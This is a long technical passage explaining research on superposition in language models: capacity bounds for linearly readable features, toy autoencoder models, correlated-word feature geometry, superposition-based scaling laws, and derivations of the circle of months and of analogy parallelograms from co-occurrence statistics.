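The definitions so far concern one feature at a time. A language model presumably needs far more features than it has dimensions, and it is not obvious that they can all be linear at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) made this a question that mathematics can answer. It first split the hypothesis in two.

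Suppose there are m features, and let z be the list of their m values for a given text. The features are *linearly represented* in d dimensions if the activation is

Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where A is a fixed matrix whose columns a₁, …, a_m are the features' directions. They are *linearly accessible* if each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·Az is within ε of zᵢ. The first condition concerns how the network writes features into the activation, and the second how easily a later layer can get them back out.

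Reading can work well even when the directions aᵢ are not perpendicular, though people often assume otherwise. Garg and colleagues show this with two features, "cat" and "happy". For example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and let the probes be b_cat = (1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1). A text with a cat value of 0.8 and a happy value of 0.5 has the activation (1.3, 0.5). The cat probe returns 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 and the happy probe returns 0.5, so both readings are exact. Neither feature affects the other's reading because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

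Garg and colleagues construct cases in which all the features' directions are nearly parallel to one another, each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to its own direction, and every feature is still readable to within ε. They do this by adding one large vector to all the directions and another to all the probes. These cases cannot occur if all the vectors must have length close to 1. The construction shows that a high cosine similarity between two feature directions does not by itself mean that the features interfere. It also makes sense that sparse autoencoders learn different weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back, and there is no need to decide which is the "true" direction.

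### How many dimensions it takes

Two features in two dimensions are easy to read perfectly, but with more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Readings can still be accurate if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one text. Garg and colleagues let at most k of the m features be active at a time, with values between −1 and 1, and require every reading to be within ε of the feature's true value for every possible choice of k features.

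If any method of decoding is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This result comes from *compressed sensing*, a theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements that Candès, Tao, Donoho and others developed in the mid-2000s. The decoder finds the list z that could have produced the activation and whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which is exactly the original list. But it has to solve a new optimisation problem for each activation, while a linear probe only computes one weighted sum.

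For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The table gives these quantities with natural logarithms, ignoring constants.

| Features m | Active at once k | Any decoder: k log(m/k) | Linear, necessary: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Linear, sufficient: k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,380 |
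| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,070 |
| 1 million | 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 138,000 |

With a million features and ten active at a time, requiring that features be read linearly raises the number of dimensions needed from about 115 to about 1,380. Storing a thousand times as many features then takes only 50% more dimensions, and in this sense a layer can store exponentially many features. But having ten times as many *active* features takes a hundred times as many dimensions.

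To see why k² log m is enough, write out the reading of feature i:

bᵢ·Az = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over the other active features j.

The sum is the interference. It has at most k terms, and exactly k when feature i is absent and k others are active, so it stays below ε if every bᵢ·aⱼ is smaller than ε/k in size. Garg and colleagues use the same vectors for directions and probes and choose every entry by a coin toss, either 1/√d or −1/√d. Each vector then has length exactly 1, and the product of two different vectors is the average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. The chance that its size exceeds ε/k is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k²). There are about m²/2 pairs of features, and all their products stay within ε/k when d is more than about 4k² log m/ε². The required d grows only with log m because the chance that a pair exceeds the limit falls exponentially with d.

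With a million features, ten active and ε = 1/2 (just enough to tell "on" from "off"), the constants in this formula raise the result from 1,380 dimensions to about 22,000, compared with the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

The proof that roughly k² dimensions are necessary is harder, because it has to rule out every choice of directions and probes. Showing that crowded directions must overlap is not enough, because overlapping directions can be harmless, as in the cat and happy example. Garg and colleagues instead consider the m × m table of products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries are close to 1. No row can have 2k other entries larger than ε/k in size, because at least k of them would share a sign, and a text with exactly k of those same-sign features active would produce a false reading larger than ε.

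The table is built from d-dimensional vectors, so its rank is at most d. A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon implies that if a table has ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than ε/k everywhere else, its rank must grow roughly as k², which is where the square comes from. So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are so many interfering pairs that some row must have 2k large entries. No row can have that many, so d cannot be that small.

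A network layer does what a linear probe does, then adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues prove that for on-or-off features these extra steps make no real difference. If the function is increasing, it can separate "on" from "off" only when a threshold on the linear reading could too. Making the activation stronger does not help either, because the signal and the interference grow by the same factor, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes.

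### What a capacity theorem leaves open

The upper bound shows that this much storage is possible, which answers the objection that a few thousand dimensions could not hold enough linear features for the linear representation hypothesis to be true. It gives no reason to think that trained models store features this way, because the proof chooses directions at random and doesn't involve training or data. Separately, experiments have found that small trained networks sometimes represent more features than they have dimensions.

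The lower bound applies when every reading must be accurate for every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur in real text. Training rewards low average error on real text, and Shi and colleagues point out that average accuracy can behave quite differently from worst-case accuracy. They also note that the bound requires k to be at most roughly the logarithm of m, the number of features, and does not cover decoders that do further nonlinear computation. A model with several layers could therefore, in principle, read features that no single probe can.

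Nobody knows the right value of k for a real model. The closest thing to an estimate comes from sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, with fewer than 300 active at a time on average. With k = 300 and m = 34 million, k² log m is about 1.6 million dimensions, far more than any known language model has, while k log(m/k) is about 3,500. This comparison proves nothing about Claude, because dictionary entries may not be the model's real features and the lower bound does not cover this value of k. It suggests, though, that if models have hundreds of features active at a time, they either tolerate substantial interference or do not read all of the features linearly.

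Garg and colleagues also point out that the next layer has a fixed number of neurons, each of which amounts to one probe. A layer may hold a million features, any one of which the next layer could read, but a next layer with only a few thousand neurons cannot read them all separately. The theorem concerns how many features one layer can store, and implies little about how several layers would compute with them.

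## Small models built to explain superposition

The capacity theorem of Garg and colleagues does not cover training, but researchers already suspected that training produces superposition, because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but these neurons seem to be rare in language models.

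Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, though, and Shi and colleagues describe two ways they can arise without it. If a network stores two features along perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the features do not overlap. Lecomte and others (2024) showed that even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, its random starting weights can put several features on one neuron, and some training penalties then keep them there. Looking at more neurons would not distinguish between these explanations, so researchers needed a network whose features they already knew.

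### An autoencoder with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built one. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses it to a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and outputs

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

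Column i of the weight matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ holds the same weights with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to write it. The list b contains one adjustable constant, or bias, per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Written out for one feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ), summed over the other features j.

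The sum is the interference.

Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves, which let them control the sparsity and importance of the features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The importance of feature i is a weight Iᵢ that sets how much an error on that feature adds to the loss, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

A network with two dimensions and five features of decreasing importance stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A control network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features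 were.

The loss shows why the ReLU matters so much. When features are very sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain a single active feature. For a feature at full strength, the loss on such inputs is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)², with the second sum over pairs i ≠ j.

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from false readings on absent features. Without the ReLU, any overlap adds to the second sum, because the square of a negative number is positive. With the ReLU, an overlap that pushes an absent feature's reading below zero adds no loss, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps. Overlap then adds to the loss only when several features are active at once, which happens less often as features become sparser.

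### Two features in one dimension

The example of one number that holds the difference between two on-or-off features is the smallest case of this network, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. If the first feature has strength 0.8 and the second is absent, then h = 0.8, the two readings before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and the output is (0.8, 0), which matches the input. If the second feature is also active at 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), so both outputs are too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two strengths.

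Compare this with storing only one feature, when both are equally important and each is active with probability p. A network that drops the second feature does best by always outputting its average, p/2, which leaves an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. A network that stores both makes errors only when both are active, which has probability p². Each feature's error is then the smaller of the two random strengths, whose square averages 1/6, so the total is p²/3. Storing both is therefore better when p is below 4/7. It reduces the error about ninefold at p = 0.1 and about a hundredfold at p = 0.01. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, storing both is better only when p is below 0.16.

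The two error curves cross at the threshold, so the better choice of weights jumps directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing. They trained networks across a grid of sparsities and importances, and the trained weights also changed abruptly.

Calculations of this kind compare only the solutions someone thought to include. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath worked out the exact loss for a version without biases and found another regime. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be about 0.7 each, so the two features point the same way and the network stores something like their sum.

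### Pentagons, tetrahedra and what they prove

With many equally important features, the network settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained it with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have products of −1/2 with one another, so each gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension. The measured shares clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape.

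| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. It is also a solution to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons spread out on a sphere when they repel one another. The resemblance follows from the loss. If all stored features have length 1, the first sum is fixed, and minimising the second means placing points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. The 30-dimensional space held many small shapes at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes did not interfere.

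These shapes fail on some inputs. If all three features of a triangle are active at the same strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

The experiment shows that sparse features and a ReLU are sufficient for training to produce superposition. This had been in doubt, since Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. The experiment can't show that a language model's features are sparse and independent, or that the language model's training penalizes errors in a similar way. The shapes are especially fragile evidence. Shi and colleagues report that a similar model by Scherlis and others, which uses a quadratic function instead of a ReLU, puts its overlapping features into one large block in cases where the ReLU network forms small polytopes. Elhage and colleagues suspected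 that the geometry was partly a quirk of their model, and thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

### Correlated words and helpful interference

Related features cluster together in language models, and the months form a circle. Neighbouring months on an evenly spaced circle are 30 degrees apart, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87. The toy loss penalises such large positive overlaps most. If language models stored features as the toy model does, related and unrelated concepts alike would spread out, and most overlaps would be negative or close to zero.

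Most of the toy experiments used independent features, but words are not independent. Elhage and colleagues also tested pairs of features that were always active together. The network stored the two features at right angles when it had room, side by side when it had less, and merged into one direction when space was tightest. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

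Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial data with text. After removing common words such as prepositions, they kept the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on 1,621,198 samples. The features are known, as in the original toy model, but their correlations come from real writing.

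Interference can help with such data. Suppose two words always appear together, and a model stores both in one dimension, each with weight 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. When both are present, each word's reading gets 1/2 from the word itself and 1/2 from its partner, for a total of 1. The readings would be wrong if one word appeared alone, but that never happens.

The general argument starts from a linear autoencoder, whose best solution is known. The matrix P = WᵀW projects the data onto the m directions along which they vary most. Suppose the n features are so correlated that the data vary along only m directions. The projection then changes nothing, so every reading is exact, and the signal and interference for feature i must add up to its true value (with the average subtracted):

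‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + interference = xᵢ, so interference = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ.

The interference is proportional to the feature's own value and supplies exactly the part that its own direction leaves out. Real text varies along more than m directions, so the match is imperfect. A ReLU and a negative bias can then remove some of the remaining false readings, so a network can use helpful interference while filtering out some of the harmful kind.

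Weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the helpful kind. Filtering requires each stored feature to have length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n. For the projection, they add up to the sum of the eigenvalues of P, which is m because m eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. With n = 10,000 words and m = 1,000 dimensions, the projection needs about a tenth of the squared weight that filtering does.

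Prieto and colleagues first checked this on twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear one did. From six to ten dimensions, it switched to opposite pairs, while the linear network kept the circular structure. Six is the fewest dimensions that can hold twelve features in opposite pairs. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. The ReLU network could therefore produce either the circle seen in language models or the pairs seen in the earlier toy model, depending on how much it had to compress the same data.

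The WikiText networks showed both effects too. With 200 dimensions, verbs, sports words and names formed separate clusters. The clusters faded by 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the months lay in a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. Words like "Christmas" pointed towards the months they appear with. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was 0.2 instead of 1, but in ordinary samples "December" and similar words raised it. When all the months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled.

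The network relied on other words even more to reconstruct "Beatles". The word's R² on new text was above 0.5, but the network could hardly reconstruct it when no other word was present. In 81% of the samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Such a word has a sensible place in the geometry but is not stored accurately. Even among words with an R² below 0.3, those with related meanings formed clusters, so a sensible arrangement of concepts is poor evidence that a network can tell each concept from its neighbours.

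This account explains circles that come from correlations in the input, but Prieto and colleagues show that some circles and maps have another cause. They trained a network to say where one American city lies relative to another, for example north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations between cities that could produce a map. The network still learned one, because coordinates are useful for the task, and linear probes recovered the positions of cities held out of the probes' training with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encoded the coordinates left accuracy at 93%, compared with 98% for the intact network, and removing them cut it to 22%. A circle or map in a language model's activations could therefore have either cause, and one way to tell is to check whether concepts that lie close together also occur together in the text. The months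 do, and Karkada and colleagues' derivation of the circle starts from that fact.

### When the network has to compute something

The networks so far only reproduce their input, while a language model has to compute new things from what it stores. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. Computing each one separately takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse, the trained network shared neurons between them and still computed the absolute values approximately.

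Later attempts to extend this result show that toy models can easily mislead. Shi and colleagues recount that in 2025 Dan Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so Braun's group concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

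Bhagat and others (2026) found that the set-up had changed the task. A fixed random matrix slightly mixed the features in the network's input, and the target included this mixture. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Each of their curves came from a single training run, and they did not work out the full mechanism.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. Under the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the other half. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors more, the network shared neurons among features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. They tested this by moving one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, and in every pair they tried, the strongest output moved to the second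 feature. Whether training on this task produces shared neurons therefore depends on the exponent in the loss. Language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, so it is hard to say which of these results would carry over to them.

### A prediction for language models

As language models grow, their loss, the average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly, roughly as a power of model size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether superposition could be the reason, and derived a prediction that they could check on full-size language models.

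They used the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with the i-th most common feature appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With strong weight decay, the model stored only the most frequent features, which they call weak superposition. When they reversed the penalty so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the model stored all the features with overlap, which is strong superposition.

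Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network drops, so it depends on how common they are. If the network stores the m most frequent features and α is above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. In a network of width m, the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a randomly chosen direction averages 1/m. The error on each absent feature is the square of its overlap with the active ones, so the loss should fall as 1/m, whatever the feature frequencies. In the trained toy networks this held until α reached about 1.5, and beyond that the loss fell faster. Liu and colleagues say they observed this change but did not derive it.

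To test the prediction, they took four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and the vector that the model uses to score that token as its direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, well within the range where the toy model predicts a loss of 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses to

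L = C/m^a + a constant for each model family and test text,

and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, published figures implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both exponents are about two margins of error below 1, but they are much closer to 1 than to the weak-superposition prediction, which is near 0 when α is near 1. It is harder to tell whether interference is the cause. Wider models usually also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers contribute their own loss, which might fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the matching exponent supports a connection but does not identify the mechanism. They suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

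Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the causes by splitting the loss into four terms:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures the amount of training, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the part that no model can remove. The formula fitted the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. However, they fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, so the fit shows that an exponent of 1 is compatible with the data and doesn't rule out others nearby. They also say that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to be conclusive about width. The more common explanation of scaling is still that the loss follows a power law because the frequencies of skills or facts in the data do. Liu and Gore suggest that this may hold early in training and their own account later.

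In Liu and colleagues' work on scaling, weight decay suppresses superposition, but in Prieto and colleagues' work on correlated words, it encourages features to share directions. The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues use independent features, which cannot help reconstruct one another, and partly because they count a feature as stored only if its vector is longer than 1/2. If five words always appear together, a network could store them in one dimension with a length of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 each and recover all five perfectly, but this measure would count them all as missing. The disagreement matters for the test on language models because nobody has shown that the 1/m law holds under the correlations found in real text.

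Even for independent features, the law holds only above a critical width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Below the critical width, the network stored some features and dropped others, though nothing in the data distinguished them, and its loss hardly depended on width. Above it, the network stored all the features and the loss fell as 1/m.

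The reason is a trade-off for each feature. Dropping it adds the same loss at any width, while storing it adds loss from interference, which shrinks as the network widens. With E features active out of n, the two losses are equal at a width of roughly E log(n/E), up to a constant. Compressed sensing gives the same formula for recovering sparse features with an unrestricted decoder. Sarkar and Deka (2026), whom Guo and colleagues cite, found something similar when they trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that follows this formula, the loss stopped improving at a floor. Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers could eventually use the relation in reverse to estimate, from a model's loss, how many features its text contains.

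## Deriving the shapes of features from the statistics of text

Prieto and colleagues found that an autoencoder placed the months in a circle, but only by training it on real word counts. Karkada and colleagues calculated the shape directly from how often month names appear near one another. Researchers had already seen the circle in language models, so the calculation explained a known result, but it also led to predictions that nobody had checked.

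### From word counts to vectors

The calculation concerns word-embedding models, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. The best known is word2vec, which Mikolov and others published in 2013. It moves a window along a text. When two words fall in the same window, training raises the dot product of their vectors, and it lowers the dot product for pairs drawn at random. Such a model can learn only from how often each pair of words occurs together.

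Let P_ij be the share of nearby word pairs that are words i and j, and let P_i be the frequency of word i. If words were arranged at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would ideally make the dot product of the vectors for words i and j equal to log(P_ij / P_i P_j), called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. But 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words cannot match every entry of the PMI table, and nobody knew which approximation training finds. The closest fit by squared error, the obvious candidate, works badly because PMI goes to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so the fit uses most of its capacity on rare pairs.

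Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a close approximation of word2vec, which holds when dot products are small. If u is the dot product for words i and j, the pair adds to the loss, up to a weight,

P_ij (u²/4 − u) + P_i P_j (u²/4 + u).

Completing the square turns this into a multiple of (u − M_ij)² plus a constant, where

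M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

Training therefore pulls each dot product towards M_ij, which stays close to the PMI for ordinary pairs but can't go below −2 or above 2. For two words that appear together twice as often as chance, M_ij is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69. For two words that never appear together, M_ij is −2 and the PMI is minus infinity.

The derivation assumes that every pair counts equally in the loss, which is roughly true under word2vec's recommended settings. A standard theorem then gives the best vectors in terms of the eigenvectors of the table M. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector describes one pattern of co-occurrence among words. A model with d dimensions learns the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and a word's coordinate for each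 pattern is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

To check the approximation, they trained models on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and gave them the standard analogy test. Word2vec scored 68.0% and the approximation 65.1%. Vectors computed directly from M, without training, scored 66.3%, while vectors from the plain PMI table scored 8.4%. The strongest patterns were recognisable topics. The words closest to the first pattern were names such as "Jones" and "Scott", which are common in biographies, and the next two patterns concerned government and places. By the hundredth pattern, the closest words had no obvious theme.

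### Why the months form a circle

Deriving the circle requires one more assumption, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. Under this assumption, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. The figure for March and April should then match the figure for October and November, and counts from Wikipedia come close to this pattern.

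Take the 12 × 12 block of M for the months, and let c(m) be the entry for two months that are m apart, counted the shorter way round the year. Each row of the block is the row above it shifted by one place, which mathematicians call a circulant matrix. Now multiply the block by a wave that completes n cycles a year and has the value cos(2πnj/12) at month j. The result for month i is

Σ c(m) cos(2πn(i + m)/12) = λ_n cos(2πni/12), where λ_n = Σ c(m) cos(2πnm/12),

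and both sums run over a full year of separations m. The sine terms that appear along the way cancel, because c is the same forwards and backwards. So the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_n, and the matching sine wave is another with the same eigenvalue.

If the vectors have enough dimensions, their dot products equal the entries of M, and dot products fix the shape of a set of points apart from rotation. A month at angle θ in the year then has the coordinates

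√λ₁ cos θ, √λ₁ sin θ, √λ₂ cos 2θ, √λ₂ sin 2θ, …

up to a common scale factor. The first pair puts the months on a circle in calendar order, and the later pairs add ripples with two or more cycles a year. This much follows from the symmetry alone. Whether the circle dominates the picture depends on whether λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, and for that the form of c matters.

On Wikipedia, c falls off roughly exponentially with the time between months. Karkada and colleagues model it as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the time on a scale that gives the whole year a length of 2. They add up this expression over all years, since a mention of April can go with the January before it or the one after. The size of the n-th wave is then

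a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

with σ as the only free parameter. Take σ = 1, so that the association weakens by a factor of e over half a year. The circle has a₁ = √(2/10.87) ≈ 0.43, and the first ripple has a₂ = √(2/40.48) ≈ 0.22. This formula is for a year divided into very many dates. The table compares it with the exact version for twelve months, and the last column gives each wave's share of the total variance of the twelve points.

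| Cycles per year | Size, many dates | Size, twelve months | Share of variance, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |

In three dimensions, the first ripple bends the ring of months into a saddle, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. Since cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, the third coordinate is high where the first is far from zero and low where the second is far from zero. The vectors for the months in word-embedding models have this shape.

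The calculated ring also matches the activations for month names in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. In a further test, Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, and the vectors for all 365 dates followed the predicted curves.

The derivation assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half of them are negative. It still predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves correctly, but usually not their overall scale. The exponential also doesn't fit the entries that pair a month with itself, but this matters less because adding the same number to every diagonal entry leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

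### Years and states

Historical years don't wrap around (1700 is not next to 2020), so the table of how often two years occur together is no longer circulant, though each entry still depends on the interval between the years. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with that interval, finding the eigenvectors reduces to solving the equation for an oscillating spring. The eigenvectors are therefore still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. For σ = 1, the first wave completes about 0.65 cycles between the earliest year and the latest, the second about 1.05 and the third about 1.56.

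The first wave mostly rises from the early years to the late ones. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Together they make an open horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples like those Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The representations of the years from 1700 to 2020 have this shape both in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B.

The theory does not account for two deviations from the shapes it predicts. The curve for word vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the symmetry fails there. In Gemma, years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations, because the model processes numbers one digit at a time.

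American states are unevenly spaced on a two-dimensional map, so Karkada and colleagues could not derive their eigenvectors by hand. They assumed that the association between two states falls off exponentially with the distance between their centres and computed the eigenvectors numerically for the 48 contiguous states. The strongest ones varied slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in word vectors, in a Google model that turns whole sentences into vectors, and in Gemma 2 2B. This is weaker evidence than the months provide, because the researchers set the two constants in the formula by eye and, for Gemma, left out the strongest component, which separated out states whose names take two tokens, such as New York.

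### Predictions that went beyond the known shapes

If every component is a wave, plotting any two against each other should trace a Lissajous curve, the looping figure an oscilloscope draws from two signals of different frequencies. Nobody had looked for these curves in word vectors before Karkada and colleagues, who found them for historical years, with roughly the frequencies and relative sizes they had calculated.

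The other prediction concerns the linear probes that read dates and coordinates from language models. To read a date, a probe has to build the straight line f(x) = x from the waves in the vector. A few slow waves give a rough line and each faster wave improves it, so the error comes from the fast waves that the probe lacks. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of a probe that uses the r strongest components falls at least as fast as 1/r for a sequence, such as dates, and 1/√r for a map of places. For a long sequence and 21 components, the squared error is at most about 6% of the variance of the dates.

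They tested the rate on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, repeatedly fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years, and the error on those years fell about as predicted. However, the proof only covers sequences that wrap around, which years do not. The result also explains why a linear probe can read dates accurately from a curve.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on how often months occur together. They set every entry of M that pairs two months to zero, as though months occurred together only as often as chance predicts, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors were close to the deleted values.

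The explanation is that many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year t_i and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

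P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K is the average over the year of g(t − t_i) g(t − t_j). The association again depends only on the time between the two words' seasons, so the symmetry that the first derivation assumed now follows from a simpler idea about seasons. It also applies to every seasonal word and not just to the months.

This makes the circle hard to remove. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Vectors with one dimension per word could reproduce the zeros left by the deletion, but vectors with 1,000 dimensions keep only the strongest patterns, so the month vectors still follow the seasonal pattern that thousands of entries share.

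To check the explanation, Karkada and colleagues built a much smaller table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. Adding more non-month words reduced the error in the reconstructed layout, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

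The experiment shows that filtering the training data to find the source of a feature can be misleading. If Karkada and colleagues had stopped after the first deletion, they might have concluded that co-occurrence was unrelated to the circle.

### Why analogies form parallelograms

The same approach explains the older observation that king − man + woman lands near queen. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, replace the position in the year with a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. Each attribute independently multiplies the rate at which two words occur together by its own factor.

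In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s when two words share the attribute's value and 1 − s when they differ. Let s be 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. "King" and "queen" agree on the first and differ on the second, so they meet 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If a and b are the two words' values for an attribute, written as +1 or −1, then

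log(1 + s·a·b) = constant + β·a·b, where β = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)).

Each attribute therefore contributes exactly one pattern to the PMI table, and each word gets one coordinate per attribute, equal to a√β. With the numbers above, king is (0.74, −0.45), man is (−0.74, −0.45) and woman is (−0.74, 0.45). King − man + woman is (0.74, 0.45), which are the coordinates of queen.

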